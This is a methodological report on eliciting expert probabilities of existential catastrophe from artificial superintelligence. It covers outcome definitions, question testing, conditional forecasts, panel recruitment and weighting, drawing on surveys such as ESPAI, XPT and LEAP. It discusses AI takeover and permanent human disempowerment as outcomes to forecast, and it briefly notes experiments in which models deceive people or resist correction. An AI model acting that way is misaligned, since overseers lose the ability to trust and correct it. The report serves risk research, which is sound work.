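# Expert elicitation of existential risk from artificial superintelligence: recruiting experts, testing questions and combining forecasts

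## Expert elicitation and the special difficulty of superintelligence risk

Expert elicitation obtains probabilities from people who know a subject when measurements are missing or too sparse. Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", and warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for research. Analysts have applied it to reactor accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. More recently, researchers have used it, or looser versions of it, to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity.

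In this report, artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, though current models already beat experts at some tasks. An existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as people surviving but losing control of their future for good. This definition is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) opens with an imagined war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. More than nine-tenths of humanity would survive, so the war would count as an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered.

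A probability for such an event is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since nobody can rerun the century and count how often the event happens. The usual way to explain a degree of belief is a bet, in which someone who holds 5% should pay up to £5 for a ticket worth £100 if the event happens. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be around to collect. A probability wheel avoids the problem. It is a disc with a coloured sector, which the expert adjusts until a spinner seems as likely to land in the colour as the event is to happen. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* mentions the wheel as a way to elicit what it calls "subjective degrees of belief". The sector spans 18 degrees for a probability of 5%, but only about a third of a degree for one in a thousand, which is hard to see and even harder to adjust.

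Someone who gives a 5% probability to an existential catastrophe from ASI by 2100 must, to be consistent, give 95% to its not happening and no more than 5% to human extinction from ASI by then. If they also think ASI has an even chance of arriving by 2100, they must believe that a catastrophe by then is 10% likely if it does arrive, because 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. People are often surprised by what their own numbers imply. They are also accepting that about one in twenty of all the things they call 5% likely should happen.

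### A stated number, a survey and an elicitation

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned that day to warn of the danger, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. People in the field call a figure like this a "p(doom)". Hubinger's estimate deserves some weight because Hubinger works on the problem and Anthropic's staff see models before the public does.

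The figure is very hard to use in a risk analysis, though. ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and the post does not specify whether the AI would have to act on its own or whether a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen would count. Another Anthropic researcher joined the exchange to warn of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years, which covers more outcomes over a shorter period, but gave no probability. By the following afternoon, Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, was reporting the original lower bound as a point estimate of 10%, with a condition ("without proper safeguards") that does not appear in the post as VandeHei and Allen quote it.

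The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an influential early opinion survey on AI risk in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups to fill in a short online form, and 170 did. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 18%.

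| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

That 18% is an average over everyone who replied. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, and they were the most worried. The average falls to 14% if the four groups are weighted equally, and to about 12% if each group is weighted by the number of people invited. Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, and the breakdown by group shows that reasonably well. The 18% was not a risk estimate, although people can easily quote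 it as one.

The question's wording is also a problem, because it gives no date and concerns machines about as good as a typical human worker, although Müller and Bostrom report the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". They asked separately how soon superintelligence would follow, and the median respondent gave a 75% chance that it would come within 30 years. Two of the four groups had attended conferences organised by Müller and Bostrom, who point out that these respondents therefore knew who was asking.

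A structured expert elicitation follows a procedure that the team fixes and documents beforehand. The team decides who qualifies as an expert and why. It tests the questions and rewrites them until different readers understand them the same way. Panel members see the same evidence and give reasons along with their numbers. Before any answers come in, the team states its aggregation rule, the formula for combining the judgements into one. In their introduction to a volume on structured expert judgement, French et al. complain that decision-makers too often consult a single expert or combine opinions by ill-informed methods, and call for panels, protocols and proper aggregation.

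These procedures let an outsider find out where a number came from and which choices it depends on, though they don't make the experts any wiser. Müller and Bostrom published the breakdown of their survey results, so a reader can at least redo the weighting, which isn't possible with Hubinger's post. There is no sharp boundary between a survey and an elicitation, and a survey with well-tested questions and a declared rule for combining the answers is close to being an elicitation.

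### Where the practice came from

The RAND Corporation, a think tank set up to advise the US Air Force, ran the first well-known study of this type in 1951. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further rounds of questionnaires narrowed the range to 167–360. The report stayed secret for about a decade. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described the method as a way to reach "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

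Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, names three features of Delphi: answers are anonymous, the organisers give the group a summary of each round before the next one, and a statistic represents the group's opinion. Dalkey also reports that opinions usually converge over successive rounds. In the bomb study, the spread of estimates shrank from a hundredfold (50 to 5,000) to about twofold (167 to 360). This convergence doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, and there has been no way to check. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaire methods.

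Nuclear engineers began using expert judgement because they needed probabilities for failures too rare to count. The 1975 US reactor safety study, WASH-1400, relied on it extensively, and by 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a structured procedure for the whole elicitation process in its NUREG-1150 study. Volcanologists adopted it under pressure from officials who had to decide whether to evacuate. Aspinall, in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, traces the need for more formal advice through a series of crises in the Eastern Caribbean. In climate science, Bamber and Aspinall published an elicitation on ice sheets and sea level in 2013, which *Nature Climate Change* later picked as one of ten highlights of its previous five years. Still, Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* describes the practice as an embarrassment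 that scientists rely on constantly "but would rather not talk about".

AI researchers answered questions about machine takeover well before Müller and Bostrom's survey. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming.

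Three later projects come up throughout this subject:

- The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, repeatedly surveys published AI researchers.
- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had domain experts debate with superforecasters, generalists with top records in short-run forecasting tournaments.
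- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute began in 2025, puts forecasting questions to a standing panel at intervals.

### Why this risk is hard to elicit

Experts estimating the risk from superintelligence have no past cases to study, whereas volcanologists can examine past eruptions and reactor engineers can often find failure records for similar pumps. Experts can use analogies, such as earlier technologies or the effect of humans on other species, but their estimates then depend mostly on which analogy they choose. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the risk at 10% to 20% and has also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

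If Hinton is right, the objection is about more than method. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the paper behind Morgan's talk, distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. Superintelligence seems to involve both kinds. Researchers know a fair amount about how training works and how present models misbehave, but far less about how a much more capable system would behave. That is a reason to ask about the parts of the problem separately and to trust some answers more than others.

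The lack of feedback is, if anything, a worse problem than the lack of precedent. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first will have given that outcome 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who began by finding them equally credible would now favour the second by 52% to 48%. If a catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the first by 10 to 1, but there may be no survivors to use it. In both cases, the result comes too late to help anyone decide which forecaster to trust today.

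Karger and colleagues describe the dilemma as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that resolve quickly may have little to do with the long-run risk, and the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. One of their remedies is to reward skilled forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, which gives feedback in days but scores people against opinion rather than outcomes. Forecasters can also be judged by their record on short-run questions, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, caution that a good record may not carry over to long-range, loosely defined questions. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, and superforecasters, who know forecasting.

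The answers also vary widely. Scribner's examples range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the variation comes from definitions, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. But Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

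With a spread this wide, the summary figure depends heavily on how the answers are combined. If a panel of five gave answers of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the median would be 1% and the mean about 12%. Both figures are correct, but a government might act quite differently on one than on the other.

Experts may also have motives that bias their answers. Critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and to bring in regulation that suits the dominant companies. VandeHei and Allen reply that dozens of insiders have sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations, and that it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen unreleased models. These points can both be true, which makes recruiting difficult because much of the best information is held by people whose employers have a large stake in the answer. Sceptics who run AI companies also have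 a stake, as do researchers whose funding depends on the risk being taken seriously. Sarma and colleagues add that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated, in which case a large panel would reduce error less than its size suggests.

A forecast can also change the outcome. If a frightening estimate leads governments to impose safeguards that prevent the catastrophe, the estimate will look wrong in hindsight.

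A team that goes ahead anyway first defines the outcome, the date and the conditions, then recruits a panel. It tests the questions and briefing materials, and settles the wording and the number format. It then runs the rounds of judgement and discussion, scores the forecasters on whatever can be scored, combines their answers, builds the risk analysis from the parts and reports the result. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, requires similar basics for every expert judgement, even the quickest: a well-defined question, suitable experts, a review of the evidence, some protection against psychological bias and a record of the reasoning.

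## Defining the outcome, the date and the conditions

Before asking experts "Will superintelligence destroy us?", the team has to define superintelligence and destruction, set a date and specify what part the AI must play. These choices can change the answer greatly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in LEAP's ninth survey, in mid-2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median was only 5% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

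### What counts as the outcome

The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median domain expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. LEAP has kept the 10% threshold, which today means more than 800 million deaths. Karger and colleagues imagine a war that kills 600 million people, which would not count as a catastrophe under this threshold.

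AI Impacts has asked the researchers who answer ESPAI about two broader outcomes. One is human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other is the worst of five options for the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence. That option is worded "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", according to *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market page on Manifold.

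| Outcome | Study | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population below 5,000 | XPT | Near-total death, even if the last few thousand might recover | Permanent subjugation; the death of 99% of people |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | ESPAI | A takeover that kills nobody | A huge death toll followed by recovery |
| More than 10% dead within five years | XPT, LEAP | Disasters from which humanity recovers | A bloodless takeover; a slow decline |
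| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | ESPAI | Whatever the respondent considers extremely bad | Any threshold or date |

Someone who expects AI to take control permanently but treat people kindly could put permanent disempowerment at 40% and mass death near zero. Disempowerment is also the hardest outcome to define. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought AI sceptics together with people worried about AI, counted extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". One of its tests for collapse was world output below $1 trillion a year, which would not be met if an AI seized power and ran a booming economy.

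The Forecasting Research Institute now has a dashboard of catastrophic risk forecasts made by AI models, and it asks the models about disempowerment separately from deaths (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Separate questions seem better because a team can add the probability of extinction to the probability of disempowerment without extinction, but it can't split a combined answer into its parts.

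"Catastrophe" can also mean something far milder. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the people alive, so these probabilities are not comparable with LEAP's.

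### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts test a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what its author meant.

Statements by leading researchers often fail the clairvoyant test. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The clairvoyant would have to ask whether "very near" runs to 2027 or to 2035, and whether one company permanently losing control of one model would count. "Meaningful" stands in for a probability, and readers could take it to mean anything from 1% to 30%.

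Suppose a team starts with "Will superintelligence destroy us soon?" and repairs it one fault at a time.

1. "Will superintelligence cause human extinction by 2100?" This gets rid of "destroy", "us" and "soon". But if the clairvoyant sees 3,000 people alive in Antarctica in the middle of 2100, is that extinction, and does "by 2100" include that year?
2. "Will superintelligence cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 1 January 2101?" Now suppose a cult releases a virus that an AI designed. The clairvoyant can't tell whether to blame the AI or the cult.
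3. "Will the human population fall below 5,000 before 1 January 2101, in a way that would not have happened without the involvement of a superintelligence during the previous year?" Suppose the AI designs viruses better than any biologist but can't run a business. Is it a superintelligence?
4. "Will the human population fall below 5,000 before 1 January 2101, in a way that would not have happened without the involvement, during the previous year, of an AI system that had outperformed the best human specialists on at least 95 of the 100 cognitive tasks in the attached list?"

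That wording is clumsy, but it leaves much less to argue about. Judging the outcome would still require a clairvoyant who knows both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The wording also leaves out disempowerment, which needs its own question, such as "Will a period of at least 50 years begin before 1 January 2101 in which no human organisation can change or shut down the AI systems that control most of the world's armed forces?" This question specifies 50 years instead of "permanent" because no human judge could ever confirm that a loss of control was permanent.

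Any question about extinction is impossible to score, even if it passes the test. Questions that the team plans to score also need a source of facts and someone to apply the rule. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), question writers drafted several versions of each question and thought up cases in which each version would give a false yes or a false no. They also weighed how much mental effort each version would demand, because precision makes questions longer. One question, on AI systems depriving people of basic freedoms, has five alternative thresholds, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

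Forecasters in a LEAP survey estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

### Cause and horizon

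The XPT's rule on causation, which McCaslin and colleagues reused, requires AI to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. It covers events that would almost certainly not have happened "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen counts if the attackers release it six months after designing it, but the one-year limit puts the case in doubt if they first keep it in a freezer for three years. A war between two governments over who will control advanced AI is harder to classify, because control of AI would be the motive but AI might play no part in the fighting. A team should decide in writing whether such cases count and show its decisions to the panel. In a study of ASI, it should also say whether a disaster involving a weaker AI counts.

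The but-for rule becomes harder to apply as AI becomes more widely used. In LEAP's ninth survey, forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that a catastrophe without AI was becoming hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers large risks in their own right. The median expert attributed about 67% of total catastrophic risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Some of that difference may come from labelling, because more disasters count as AI disasters if AI has a role in every army and laboratory. The institute sensibly also asked about catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for 2100 was 15% for catastrophe from any cause and 10% for catastrophe from AI.

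The time horizon can matter as much as the cause. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was about 20 percentage points higher. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. The longer horizon doesn't explain all of the change, because the organisers also widened the outcome to include major population decline and very low well-being. Even so, the sceptics would have seemed almost unworried from the 2100 figures alone. Asking about several dates takes little extra effort and shows whether people disagree about how likely the harm is or about when it will come.

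### Superintelligence and its stand-ins

The 100-task list in the rewritten question is one way to define ASI precisely. Most studies use a vaguer definition or a lower threshold. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a path on which AI "outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to this report's definition but doesn't specify how many tasks count as "virtually all".

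The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the measurable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) used in LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026. The system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. This standard is lower than ASI, but an ASI that its developers kept to themselves would not meet it. A footnote to the same post instead requires the system to exceed "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, so even a clairvoyant would need to know which definition applies before answering the question.

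The institute will treat AGI as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists. This rule gives a clear answer on a fixed day, but it requires panellists to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology.

Using a benchmark score as the condition avoids the need for the vote. For its dashboard, the institute asks AI models to forecast what the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, will be in six months. The models then forecast the probability of catastrophe if the score is higher or lower. For a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Anyone can look up the score, but nobody knows which score would amount to superintelligence.

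These difficulties partly explain why most surveys ask about AI in general. Respondents don't have to agree on what ASI is or whether it will come, and the answer includes disasters from weaker systems, which a government would also want to prevent. But two quite different views can produce the same number. Someone who thinks ASI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does will say 5%. So will someone who puts those chances at 10% and 50%, though the second person has far more reason to want ASI stopped.

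### Conditional questions and LEAP's ninth survey

A conditional question asks the expert to assume that some event happens. ESPAI's five-option question asks researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, so their answers are not estimates of the overall chance of disaster. Headlines often omit the condition, as with LEAP's eighth survey, where respondents gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, but the institute's heading implies 50%.

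The condition also needs a date. "If ASI exists by 2100, will it cause a catastrophe by 2100?" could give ASI anywhere from a week to 70 years to do harm, depending on when it arrives. A fixed window, such as 20 years after arrival, is easier to interpret.

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is the fullest recent example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported 339 experts on the panel. Superforecasters and members of the public also answered the survey. Forecasters gave the probability that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period, under each of two scenarios for the state of AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research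 Institute has also published the experts' medians with no scenario assumed.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No condition | Implied weight on rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

If experts assume rapid progress, their median forecast of the risk rises by a factor of 5 for 2050 and 2100, and by a factor of more than 12 for 2030. Their unconditional medians are close to what a constant risk of about 0.07% a year would give, which is 0.3% by 2030, 1.7% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. This is surprising, because most people expect the technology to change a great deal.

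The survey's rapid scenario is the closest to ASI, but the 10% is not an estimate of existential catastrophe from ASI. It includes disasters from which humanity would recover and excludes a takeover without mass death.

The last column of the table is a coherence check. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, the unconditional probability would be a weighted average of the probabilities under each. The weight on rapid progress would then be the unconditional figure minus the slow figure, divided by the rapid figure minus the slow figure. For 2100, this gives (5 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or about 38%. Since both scenarios describe AI in 2030, the weight should be the same in every row. With a weight of 25%, the 2100 figure would be 4% instead of 5%.

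A difference of one percentage point is small, and medians can be inconsistent with each other even when every expert's answers are coherent. For example, three experts might all give rapid progress a 25% chance. The first puts the risk for 2100 at 0% under slow progress and 20% under rapid progress, the second at 2% and 10%, and the third at 6% under both. Their unconditional risks are therefore 5%, 4% and 6%. The medians are 2% under slow progress, 10% under rapid progress and 5% unconditionally, the same as LEAP's. Together they imply a 38% chance of rapid progress, although all three experts said 25%. The team therefore has to check coherence separately for each expert.

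An intermediate scenario also changes the calculation. If experts assign probabilities of 38% to slow progress, 39% to moderate progress and 23% to rapid progress, all three unconditional medians fit a risk under moderate progress of about 0.1% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported a similar figure for rapid progress in an earlier LEAP result, but as the share of panellists whom the average expert expected to choose "rapid" as the best match, not as a probability. We therefore can't infer from the table alone how likely experts think rapid progress is.

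Conditional forecasts can also mislead about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a carbon tax that looks useless because governments adopt it only once Florida is under water. Experts might likewise forecast a higher risk for a world in which governments sign a strict AI treaty, because governments would be likelier to sign one after a terrifying accident. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to have forecasters imagine that the policy takes effect at once, with everything else unchanged.

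### Indicators and conditional trees

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, so teams also look for nearer events that bear on the long-run risk. Karger and colleagues proposed arranging these events in a conditional tree, in which each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen" and forecasters give new probabilities on each branch. In their invented example, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI passes a demanding programming test by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. It is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series. They rate branching events by the Evidence Ratio, which is the gap between the average forecasts on the two branches divided by the typical spread of forecasts within each branch.

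That formula ignores how likely the event is. McCaslin and colleagues used a measure called the value of information, which takes it into account. Write U for extinction from AI by 2100 and c for the indicator event. The value of c is then

P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability has moved from another. Dividing by the largest possible value gives the share of the uncertainty about U that the answer is expected to remove.

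If a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 5%, learning whether an event with a 20% chance of happening, which would raise that probability to 15%, has occurred removes about 10% of the uncertainty on average. For an event that would raise it to 50% but has a 0.1% chance of happening, the reduction is about 0.4%, because the event almost certainly won't happen and the forecaster will then learn almost nothing.

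To find candidate events, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and that would change their minds about extinction. A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, because drafting rules was not the experts' main strength. Eight sceptical superforecasters then gave quick judgements on all 75 and spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. The survey software checked that each forecaster's probability of extinction, P(U), exceeded the probability of the event, P(c), multiplied by the probability of extinction if the event happened, P(U|c). For example, a forecaster who puts extinction at 1% can't consistently give an event a 20% chance and extinction a 10% chance if it happens, because those two figures imply at least a 2% chance of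 extinction.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The top question for 2030, on AI depriving people of basic freedoms, ranked where it did among superforecasters because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

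Forecasters may also read more into an indicator than its author intended. For one question, they considered how their risk estimates would change if no AGI had passed tests of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people intend, by 2070. The experts raised their estimates by half on average. The superforecasters lowered theirs by a fifth, perhaps because they inferred that a world without aligned AGI would probably have no AGI at all.

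Even a good indicator may do little to resolve disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to narrow the gap between the sceptics and the worried group by about 1 percentage point, out of roughly 20.

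## Choosing and recruiting the panel

A risk estimate depends heavily on how many sceptics and how many worried people the team recruits. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration had only 22 participants, split between two sides whose estimates were far apart. Such a panel is useful for finding out why people disagree, but its overall median would mean very little, because adding two or three people to either side could shift it from one group's answers to the other's.

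### The candidates

AI researchers know how AI systems are built and trained, and their publications make them easy to find. But a researcher can publish on image compression at a leading AI conference without ever thinking about catastrophe. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only 10.3% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. Senior respondents' answers differed only modestly from those of the whole group. Of all respondents, 58% put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

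Safety specialists have spent years studying the question, and they know the experiments in which models deceive people or resist correction. But many of them chose the job because they were already worried. Theology has the same selection problem, since theologians know the arguments for God better than anyone but few atheists become theologians.

Economists and policy experts know how quickly firms adopt new technology and how governments behave in a crisis, which may matter as much as how the models work. In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts differed little, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. But those surveys covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, so the four groups could still disagree about catastrophe.

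Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. They are used to working with small probabilities, and few have a career that depends on AI being dangerous or safe. They are also much easier to recruit than AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute invited 67 superforecasters to join LEAP and 60 took part, a far higher rate than in any survey of AI experts. Their records, however, come mainly from geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon.

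Language models are the newest candidates. They answer within hours and never drop out, but they raise problems of their own.

Nobody has shown how much weight each group deserves, so a team should recruit from several groups and publish their answers separately. A reader who trusts superforecasters more than safety specialists can then give the superforecasters' figures more weight.

### Lists, applicants and nominations

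A team can invite everyone on a published list. For ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues gathered about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but about 1,600 didn't work. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group. In the invitation, they described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. After at least four reminders, they had 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses.

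If the panel is drawn from a public list of people who have published AI research, outsiders can check who was eligible, and organisers can't quietly leave out people whose views they dislike. But the list excludes company engineers who don't publish and nearly everyone in economics and policy. It also gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory.

Inviting more people doesn't necessarily reduce non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who don't. In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published a survey of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on ESPAI's methods, it was 53% larger than ESPAI, which makes about 4,250 replies, but its response rate was only 4%. The team must therefore have approached around 100,000 people. AI Impacts adds that the team apparently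 excluded 20% of completed surveys and doesn't seem to have reported any attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is defending its own survey here, so its comparison isn't neutral. Still, 96% of the people the UCL team approached didn't answer, and the extra 1,500 replies don't show what those people think.

For the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute advertised for applicants instead. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and analysts reviewed their backgrounds and chose 80 experts. Of these, 32 specialised in AI, and the others in nuclear, biological or climate risk or in long-run risks generally. Screening applicants suits a study that asks for months of work, because they have already shown some commitment. But the analysts could choose only from volunteers, and people who volunteer for a tournament on existential risk tend to think the subject important. About 42% of the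 experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest dangers facing humanity.

Nomination is the usual method for small panels that need rare knowledge, such as experience of testing unreleased models. The organisers choose people directly or ask respected figures to suggest names, but people may recommend colleagues who think as they do. LEAP's organisers let invitees recommend others, which produced 172 further invitations. A recommended person had to meet the criteria for another part of the panel or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). This rule excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled. A citation threshold is a reasonable check on competence but doesn't ensure a range of opinion.

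LEAP combines lists with nominations. Its organisers drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at well-funded AI companies and researchers at influential policy institutes. They later extended the lists because too few people had joined. Of the 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys, 119 were in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

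People in industry were the hardest to recruit. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the extended industry list (3%) took part, compared with 96 of the 881 on the policy list (11%). Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents, although the organisers defined "ties" broadly enough to include anyone working on AI safety.

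Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences with raking, a standard polling method that adjusts each person's weight until the panel matches the original list on chosen characteristics. Suppose that 60% of panellists with ties to effective altruism and 20% of the others put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Without weights, the first group makes up 28% of the panel, so the share of all panellists giving at least 10% would be 0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 20, or about 31%. Weighting the first group down to 14%, its share of the original list, reduces the result to about 26%.

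Raking made no meaningful difference to the results of LEAP's first three surveys. That is reassuring for questions about electricity use or mathematics benchmarks, but panelists' ties to effective altruism probably affect their answers more on questions about catastrophe. Raking also works only if the laboratory staff who joined think like those who declined.

### Size, workload and conflicts of interest

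If 40% of a random sample of 2,778 researchers give a particular answer, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. For a sample of 32, it is about 17 points. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the XPT AI experts' median of 3%. A team needs far more people to compare subgroups than to produce one overall figure.

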